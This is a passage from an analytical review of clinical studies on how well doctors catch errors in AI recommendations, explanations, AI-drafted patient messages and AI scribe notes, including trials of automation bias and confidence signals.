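The last row is close to an estimate for the AI Clinician itself. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four kinds of hazardous choice, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure. Across 984,269 points in past intensive care records, doctors had made one of these choices about 2.2% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have recommended one about 2.0% of the time. The true rate of unsafe recommendations is presumably higher, since a dose can be dangerous without fitting any of the four descriptions.

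The table suggests that a hospital couldn't learn much about an AI's safety by counting how often doctors stop its recommendations. As the AI improves from 50 unsafe recommendations in 1,000 to 20, the number of stops falls only from about 317 to about 301, because nearly all of them concern safe doses. Someone would have to review the individual cases to notice the improvement.

Some of the 276 stops of safe doses may have been reasonable. In this study, "safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme, and nobody knows which dose was best for the patient. Given identical information, the doctors differed widely in their own first choices. In the companion paper, a doctor's fluid dose was on average 217 ml an hour away from the group's mean. A doctor who thinks a patient already has too much fluid could reasonably stop a dose that another doctor would give.

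Caution about the AI probably also played a part. When the researchers tried out the cases on colleagues beforehand, the colleagues agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The doctors in the simulation stopped 29% of the doses labelled safe, even though they had been briefed on the difference between disagreeing with a dose and stopping it. They also knew that the AI was unproven on new patients, and it is sensible to stop an untested system from delivering a drug automatically.

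The labels are also uncertain because some choices marked hazardous may have been safe. One of the four hazardous choices in the 2022 analysis was to give no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Doctors had done this at 53.7% of the points where blood pressure was low. Festor and colleagues suggest that some of them were deliberately tolerating low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

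Stopping a safe dose can mean worse treatment for the patient if the AI is better than the doctor. Researchers build such systems hoping to improve on current practice, so a useful one will sometimes recommend a dose that doctors find odd. The doctor has to reject the odd doses that are harmful and accept those that are improvements, often with no explanation of why the AI chose them. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A doctor who stops every unfamiliar dose will avoid the AI's worst errors but gain little from using it.

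### Less obvious errors

The 83% catch rate probably overstates what doctors would do on a real ward, mainly because the unsafe doses were extreme. The researchers chose doses that most specialists would find inappropriate, and they acknowledge that this could inflate the rate. The doctors also had no deadline and nothing else to attend to, and after seeing one extreme dose they had good reason to watch for another. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors' vigilance had little chance to fade.

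A few features of the study could have made the doctors' task harder than usual. Intensive care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose within a reasonable range, so choosing exact hourly doses was unfamiliar. Each case also showed the patient at only one moment, whereas on a ward the doctor could watch how a patient responded to one dose before setting the next. These differences are unlikely to outweigh the advantage of having such obvious errors to catch.

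Hospitals have the least need to rely on doctors to catch extreme doses, because software can check for them. In their 2022 work, Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for the four hazardous choices, and it recommended them at 18,929 points in the records instead of 20,079. The reduction was modest, but a penalty only discourages a choice, whereas a fixed rule could block a maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure, or at least hold it until a doctor confirmed it. Doctors' judgement matters most for doses that look reasonable in general but are wrong for a particular patient, and the simulation's unsafe recommendations included no such doses.

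*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 past sepsis patients had received. The AI improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave the AI's advice to 228 US critical care physicians for six complex treatment decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

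These figures set a lower limit on how often the physicians overcame bad advice. The AI's advice was not optimal in 68.2% of decisions. Even if the physicians accepted every optimal recommendation, they must have chosen the optimal treatment in at least 36% of the remaining decisions to reach 56.3% overall.

The 36% isn't directly comparable with Imperial's 83%, because rejecting a dangerous dose is easier than working out the best treatment. Still, the figure shows that doctors can often improve on advice that is poor but not absurd. Less prescriptive advice, meant to leave more of the reasoning to doctors, did not improve their decisions and led to optimal choices only 42.9% of the time.

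### Whether explanations help

Many developers and regulators hope that explanations will help clinicians catch AI errors. A doctor who sees a strange dose could read why the AI chose it, find a flaw in the reasoning and reject the dose. Nagendran and colleagues checked whether this happened in the Imperial simulation by recording where doctors looked. The eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. Six of the 19 were senior, a smaller share than in the full group.

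The four explanations appeared around the recommended dose:

- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- the change it predicted in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five pieces of patient data that counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation

Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the dose was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the dose. Doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. This difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real one. The doctors also did not look back more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after an unsafe recommendation.

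Each doctor in the simulation had to assess the patient and choose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, so an extreme one would have stood out beside their own number. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) notes that making people form their own judgement before they see AI advice can reduce overreliance. Doctors might therefore accept more unsafe doses from a system that shows its recommendation first.

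The eye-tracking results are weak evidence against explanations in general. The researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so careful reading could not have revealed a flaw specific to the unsafe dose. Doctors nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, and their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. In their earlier experiment with written cases, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to their prescribing. A hospital will therefore learn little about whether an AI's explanations help by asking staff whether they like them.

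#### Explanations that showed the error

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations that revealed what was wrong with an AI's predictions. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see the predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. They assessed two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

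The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its explanations were heatmaps that highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have seen that the model was not detecting pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

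| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant (2.3 points, from −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment can't exclude a benefit of up to seven points, but even that would leave clinicians worse off than they were without the AI. The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, which means clinicians were mostly accepting diagnoses that the patient didn't have. Jabbour said in the same article that her team had designed the explanations to be obvious and had expected the clinicians to notice.

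Heatmaps seemed to help far more in the Milan mammogram experiment, where they could apparently conflict with the altered advice. Jabbour's heatmaps came from the same biased model as the predictions. Her participants also weren't radiologists, and many may not have known what a heatmap over the collarbones implied. Training might help with that, but the trial didn't include any.

The break-even calculation from the first section also applies here if we treat the biased model as a wrong AI. Without heatmaps, the AI improves average accuracy as long as fewer than about 20% of cases come from the biased model (2.9 divided by 14.2). With heatmaps, the limit is about 33% (4.4 divided by 13.5), but all four numbers are uncertain, so the comparison is very rough. Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. A model that over-diagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 could improve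 average accuracy while harming the oldest patients.

#### Studies in which explanations seemed useful

Several later experiments report benefits from explanations, but mostly when the AI is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

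*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of explaining an AI's insulin doses to clinicians. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, then with the dose and a list of the factors behind it. On average, their doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units at first, then 1.01, then 0.89. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and it came after the clinicians had already seen each case twice. Their confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49, so the explanations clearly increased confidence but may not have improved accuracy.

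He and colleagues also tried faulty explanations in 10 cases. They kept the AI's dose but randomly recombined the factors and their supposed effects, so that the explanation contradicted medical knowledge. The benefit of AI assistance shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians, which suggests that the clinicians at least read the explanations. However, the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may reflect clinicians reasonably becoming less sure of a dose when the reasons for it made no sense.

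Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older LLM, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

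Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures for wrong answers don't support this well. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation followed a wrong one 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief text that came with it was correct. The reasoning therefore gave no visible extra protection, although GPT-4 was wrong on only four or five of the 20 cases in these two groups, too few to detect a small effect.

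Some of the 7.2-point gain came from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of diagnoses right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% when it gave plain answers. The group that saw the reasoning stayed ahead after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three forms of output were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. The reasoning may also have persuaded radiologists to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have doubted, which is useful but doesn't help them catch errors.

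The list of five diagnoses did worse. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63.3% of cases if the accompanying explanation was correct and in 80.0% if the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. A developer might reasonably expect such a list to encourage doubt, because doctors are used to weighing several possible diagnoses. A rule that only requires an AI to explain its diagnosis would allow both this format and the step-by-step one.

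## Doctors approving messages and notes drafted by AI

A doctor who checks an AI-drafted message or clinical note has to judge a whole text, rather than a single dose or diagnosis. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply to a patient's message, which the doctor edits and sends. AI scribes turn a recording of a consultation into a note for the doctor to sign.

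### Four flawed replies

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such replies in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and "send" in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and each error took something different to catch:

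- One draft misspelt the name of a medicine. The mistake was on the page, so the doctor had to read closely and know the drug.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The doctor had to know that the guidance had changed.
- One failed to respond to urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Nothing in the draft pointed to the danger, so the doctor had to find it in the patient's message.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Both conditions can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so the doctor had to think of a second diagnosis when the first one seemed to fit.

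Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and that just one doctor dealt with all four.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 failed to fix each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft without fully correcting the error. A hospital that took edits as proof of careful review would be wrong about those doctors.

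Afterwards, 15 of the doctors (75%) said the drafts were safe to use. All but one of the doctors had sent at least one error, so at least 14 of these 15 had done so. Their answer is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and a doctor who misses an error has no reason to lower their opinion of the drafts. A hospital therefore can't rely on a staff survey to find out whether its drafts are safe.

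Every message came with a draft, so the simulation did not measure how well doctors reply without one. Some doctors might have overlooked the child's ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This seems to count against the idea that omissions are harder to see, but four errors are too few to separate how visible an error is from how serious it is. The clot and the ketoacidosis were emergencies, which should have made doctors more alert, whereas a doctor who noticed a misspelt medicine might have thought it too minor to fix.

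### Editing compared with judging a recommendation

These doctors fixed about a third of the flawed drafts, whereas the intensive care doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses. Those doses were extreme, but the intensive care doctors also had their own dose to compare with the AI's. A doctor who opens a drafted reply usually has nothing to compare it with. If the draft discusses a stomach virus, the doctor will probably edit the advice on stomach viruses rather than question whether the patient has one.

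Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, observed nine eye surgeons in India answering common questions about cataract surgery, writing some answers from scratch and editing AI drafts for others. The surgeons edited only 34 of 144 drafts (23.6%), making 39 deletions and 14 additions. One surgeon left in advice to wait a week before washing the hair, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". Another said that when she wrote from scratch, she kept wondering whether she had forgotten something; a finished draft gives a doctor less reason to wonder what is missing.

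Even so, the drafts improved the answers. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of those that began as AI drafts.

AI drafts often leave out questions that a clinician would ask the patient. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' replies to patients with drafts from several language models. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with only 2% of the drafts from three small models that had not been adapted to the task. Of those drafts, 89% offered a medical assessment, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. Some of the clinicians were writing ideal replies for the study and may have asked more questions than they would on a busy day.

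Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives an example from the study in which a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft said the medication might require some adjustment to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The draft would have read as a complete answer to anyone who hadn't thought of pregnancy.

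### An invented splint

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency doctors in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 past patients by hand, take an hour's break, and then produce notes for the same patients by editing AI drafts. An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied.

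Five of the six doctors removed the invented splint from the draft, and the least experienced left it in. They had read the same case and written their own note earlier in the session, which doctors don't normally do before seeing a draft. But they had never met the patient, and a doctor who had treated the patient would probably remember that there was no splint.

Song and colleagues looked for the omitted items in the doctors' handwritten notes and found that 21 of 36 notes lacked them too. They suggest the missing details weren't critical to safety. That may be right, but in the other 15 notes a doctor working alone had thought the item worth including. The audit did not check whether those doctors restored it when they edited the draft, so the study can't show how many omissions they failed to catch.

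Three other emergency doctors rated all the notes without knowing how each was written. They gave the unedited drafts an average of 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited notes 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The small advantage of unedited drafts over edited ones disappeared when Song and colleagues counted only the raters' first look at each case. Average ratings are also a poor measure of rare errors, because one invented splint in 50 drafts barely changes them.

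### Notes from recorded consultations

A doctor who was in the consultation should be well placed to check an AI scribe's note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis assessed drafts from their own clinics. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained something invented. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

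Doctors noticed these errors when asked to look for them, so the count would miss a detail left out of the draft if the doctor had also forgotten it. Taylor and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained in the signed notes, and the amount of editing is a poor substitute. Doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, but 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported problem, so all of the unedited notes may have been fine. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that little research has compared real drafts with the notes clinicians finally signed.

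An older study of dictation, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 75 discharge summaries from speech recognition to signature. Professional transcriptionists reduced the errors from 3,892 to 195, and 163 remained in the versions doctors signed. Between transcription and signature, medication errors fell from 14 to six, but all nine diagnosis errors and all 14 physical examination errors remained. Office notes improved more, with 53 of 128 errors remaining after signature. Most errors in both kinds of document were in ordinary English, and an AI scribe that composes notes can make kinds of errors that dictation software can't.

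An AI scribe can record an examination that never happened. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. Two of them recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing a rash. Of the 565 unreviewed notes, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure. In a sample of the notes, that rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard of review.

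The clinician on that call could have caught the false examination from memory, but memory doesn't help when the clinician also heard the wrong thing. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations with 20 interpreter errors, half of them in interpreting what the patient said. One scribe carried eight of those ten errors into the note, and the other carried all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would find that the note matched what they had heard, however carefully they checked.

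### The time a full check takes

Saving time is a major reason for using drafts, so it matters how much time doctors would still save if they checked every draft fully. In the cataract study, answers took an average of 52.0 seconds to write from scratch and 27.9 seconds with a draft. When the surgeons edited a draft, they took 50.2 seconds, so nearly all of the saving came from drafts they left unchanged.

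The averages imply that surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each unedited draft, roughly enough to read 60 words once carefully. If a full check, such as working out what the answer should contain before accepting it, added 24 seconds per draft, the drafts would no longer save time. The questions were general, and a doctor answering a particular patient might also need to open the patient's record.

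The emergency doctors' median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0 with drafts, although some of the drop may reflect familiarity with the cases. Opening a few test results to verify a note could easily use up the time saved. Notes from recorded consultations take longer to check. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

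Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing a draft would need if a clinician wanted it to match their own reply. Let P be the share of the draft that could stay, and R the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. Their score is

2PR/(P + R)

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if nothing matches. They interpret it as the fraction of editing work that the draft saves. The best commercial model scored 0.26. On average, about a fifth of its draft could stay, and more than half of the clinician's reply was missing.

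However, the score was only 0.24 when one clinician's reply served as the draft for another clinician. Most of the supposed editing therefore reflects differences between competent clinicians, and a doctor who only wanted to remove errors would edit much less.

The researchers had 146,000 portal conversations but used nearly all of them to train models. They used software to score the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. Dartmouth's article says that doctors may spend longer editing replies than writing them, which is plausible for poor drafts, but the study did not time any clinicians. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it.

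Results from live systems are mixed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one trial in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. In another study, drafts saved no measurable time, but clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. That relief is valuable, but some of it may come from thinking less about each reply, and checking each draft fully would bring that effort back.

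### Links, automatic checks and fewer drafts

A developer could link each statement in a draft to the part of the record or recording that supports it. A doctor who looked for the source of the splint or the telephone examination would find none. Links would not have helped with the omitted CT scan, because a statement missing from the draft can't be linked. They also wouldn't expose an interpreter's error, because the recording contains the interpreter's words and would appear to support the statement. Links seem a sensible way to help doctors spot invented statements, but there is little sign that anyone has measured whether clinicians catch more errors with them.

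Automatic checks use a second language model to compare the note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one that had a single planted error. They tested eight versions of the usual check, which asks a model to find problems in a note. Guessing would pick out the flawed note in 50% of pairs. The checks gave it the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing.

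The checks improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. This gives it specific items to look for, unlike the question "is anything missing?" One version found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A more elaborate version found 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both had trouble when a fact missing from one section appeared under another heading.

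Suppose that 180 of 1,000 notes have an omission, as in Taylor's pilot. The first version would flag about 66 of them and miss the other 114, and it would also flag about 51 complete notes. Doctors might then read the unflagged notes less carefully, as people seemed to do with prescriptions that raised no alert. Fox and colleagues had clinicians judge whether the flags were right, but did not test whether doctors produce better notes when they have the flags.

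A third part of the cataract study tested a different editing process on a small scale. The surgeons couldn't edit the draft directly and instead told the AI what to change. They revised 35.4% of drafts this way, and other surgeons rated the resulting answers as slightly less harmful than directly edited ones. But each revised answer took 85.3 seconds, longer than writing one from scratch, and the AI sometimes deleted the wrong sentence.

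Hospitals could also limit which messages get a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined a New York health system that generated drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. If one draft in five saves 24 seconds, as in the cataract study, staff lose that time again if they spend an average of six seconds on each draft they don't use.

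Fewer drafts might also be safer. Hu and colleagues describe a small test in which GPT-4 gave appropriate and complete answers to all the simple administrative questions but only 75% of the complex medical ones. In a simulation with cancer patients' messages, about 7% of drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. Deciding which messages are simple is difficult, because software that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach virus could also classify the child's message as routine. A cruder rule, such as not drafting replies to any message that mentions a new symptom, wouldn't rely on the software's diagnosis. The New York study measured how staff used drafts rather than how many errors they sent, so it can't show whether such a rule would protect patients.

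## Doctors trained in AI and given wrong diagnoses

A hospital worried about missed AI errors might start by teaching its doctors how AI goes wrong. In 2025, researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan tested doctors who had already had such teaching. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), describes a plan to measure automation bias in doctors who consult ChatGPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, about a diagnosis.

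The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources, but they didn't have to. Half of the doctors could see the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

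About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* also reports scores of 76.1% and 90.5%, respectively, for the final diagnosis alone.

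The overall score also depended mainly on the final diagnosis, so a doctor who adopted a wrong one lost most of the marks for that case. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. The best final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned nine, while every other item was worth one point at most.

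The averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference in the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 30% of the doctors never consulted ChatGPT, so its errors can't have misled them. Among those who did, the difference would be about 40 points. These figures are rough, because a doctor who spotted one error might also have trusted the sound recommendations less.

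### What the 14 points measure

Flawed advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points even after 20 hours of training. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result doesn't show whether training reduced the loss. Untrained doctors might have lost more points, or the same number.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it did not measure doctors' unaided accuracy (u in the break-even calculation). It compared their accuracy when the AI was right (a) with their accuracy when it was wrong (b). Without u, the trial cannot show how much of the gap between a and b is accuracy gained from correct advice (a − u) and how much is accuracy lost to wrong advice (u − b).

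Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy in their trial of biased pneumonia predictions. About four-fifths of the difference in accuracy between clinicians shown standard predictions and those shown biased ones came from the biased predictions lowering accuracy below the unaided level. That share may have been very different in Lahore, because correct LLM advice seems to help doctors there much more.

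An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, randomly assigned 60 doctors trained in using LLMs to work with or without one, and 58 finished. Those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If correct advice raised scores as much in the 2025 trial, losing it in half of the cases would lower them by nearly 14 points, which is the whole gap observed in that trial.

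That match is partly luck, since the two trials may have used different cases and scoring, and doctors in the earlier one could question a live LLM. But it means the wrong advice in the 2025 trial may have done little harm beyond the loss of correct advice. Some further harm is still likely, given how often wrong AI output made radiologists miss cancers they could find alone. The amount matters to a hospital because, if most of the gap comes from losing correct advice, doctors with a fallible AI are no worse off when it is wrong than doctors without one.

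*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* shows that doctors trained in AI do far better with an LLM than without one. It also concludes that AI education is critically needed, but its results don't establish this. Both groups had the education, and untrained doctors might have gained as much from the LLM.

### A traffic light from three models

The Lahore university's follow-up trial tested a confidence signal. It gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases and optional recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, and a percentage confidence rating and coloured light for each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports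 that this group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The registry entry, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the researchers planned to compute the light. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 itself) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. Let m be the mean of the three ratings, and B the benchmark accuracy in the notice. The light is then

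- red if m is below B
- orange if m is above B but below 100%
- green if m is 100%.

Suppose B is 90% (an invented figure). Ratings of 95, 95 and 60 have a mean of 83.3, so the light is red. If the lowest rating were 85, the mean would be 91.7 and the light orange. One model's rating can therefore trigger a warning, but only if it is very low. Green is hard to reach, because a single rating of 99 rules it out.

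The threshold is rather arbitrary. If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 80%, the ratings of 95, 95 and 60 would produce an orange light instead of a red one for the same patient. The benchmark measures how often the model answers test questions correctly, which is a weak guide to how much doubt should trigger a warning in a particular case.

The doctors got the notice and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them raised the scores. The light seems the more likely cause. A doctor who is told that ChatGPT is wrong in, say, one case in ten still doesn't know which case, and Skitka's students followed their flight aid even though they thought it less reliable than it was. The light points to particular recommendations and gives the doctor what amounts to a second opinion from other models, which the comparison group didn't have. The trial describes its method as a behavioural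 nudge, but the scores may have risen because the doctors had more information.

If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. This can't be compared directly with the damage in the first trial, where the equivalent figure was 28 points, because the follow-up used a different model and different doctors. The follow-up also had no group with error-free advice, so we can't tell how much of the damage the light undid.

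#### Errors that the models share

The trial tested the light on errors that people had planted in the recommendations. GPT-5.1's own answer to such a case was probably different from the flawed one it was rating, which should make a low rating more likely.

With a natural error, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistake, probably highly, so the warning would depend on Claude and Gemini. If B were 90% and GPT-5.1 gave a rating of 95, the other two ratings would have to average below 87.5 to turn the light red. That might happen if Claude and Gemini found the right diagnosis themselves. If the case misled them in the same way, the light would stay orange or even turn green.

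The number of errors that would go unflagged depends on how often the models fail on the same cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the other two models each miss one error in ten, independently, both will miss only about one of the 100. But if 40 of the 100 errors come from cases that mislead all three models, at least 40 will pass without a red light. Planted errors can't show which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

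Different models may fail in the same way. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a study in which several LLMs averaged 84.8% on text-only radiology questions. Their average fell to 63.7% when the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority, and to 80.4% when it contained a misleading anchor. These averages don't show whether the models chose the same wrong answers. Still, a referral letter that quotes a senior colleague's mistaken diagnosis could plausibly mislead all three models behind the light.

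AI confidence ratings may also be unreliable. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 200-case test that deducts points for confident wrong answers and gives zero for "I don't know". Claude Fable 5 led on that measure, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy. The most accurate model may therefore not give the most reliable confidence ratings.

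An error that the light misses could be more dangerous than one shown without a light. People checked prescriptions less carefully when the software raised no alert, and radiologists missed more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. The researchers planned to keep standard safety warnings on screen even with a green light, but such general warnings did little for Skitka's students. Before relying on the light, a hospital could test it by collecting recommendations that ChatGPT had got wrong without being told to and counting how many received a red light. It would also need to count red lights on correct recommendations, since those could persuade doctors to reject good advice.

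### Practising on AI errors

Neither Lahore trial compared one kind of training with another. The 20-hour course covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but a doctor can learn that LLMs make plausible mistakes and still fail to recognise one in a particular patient's case.

Practice on planted errors might work better if doctors are told straight away which ones they missed. The doctors in Biro's simulation of patient messages got no such feedback, and most of them called the drafts safe. Doctors rarely get it in ordinary clinical work either, or get it only months later.

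Such practice could fall short in at least two ways. Doctors might learn to spot only the kinds of error that teachers tend to plant, such as a wrong drug dose. They might also check carefully for a week and then relax when real errors turn out to be rare. A useful trial would compare practice and feedback with a lecture of the same length, then test both groups some months later on new kinds of error. The test should include problems that the AI fails to mention, because explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced only the errors they made by following wrong directives.

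Medical schools have begun to try related exercises. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, then ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced them. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI, 26 became less accurate, and 94 showed no change in accuracy.

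The weakest students gained most, but they also had the most room to improve, and some would probably have done better on a second attempt without any AI. The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the AI or whether the lecture helped.

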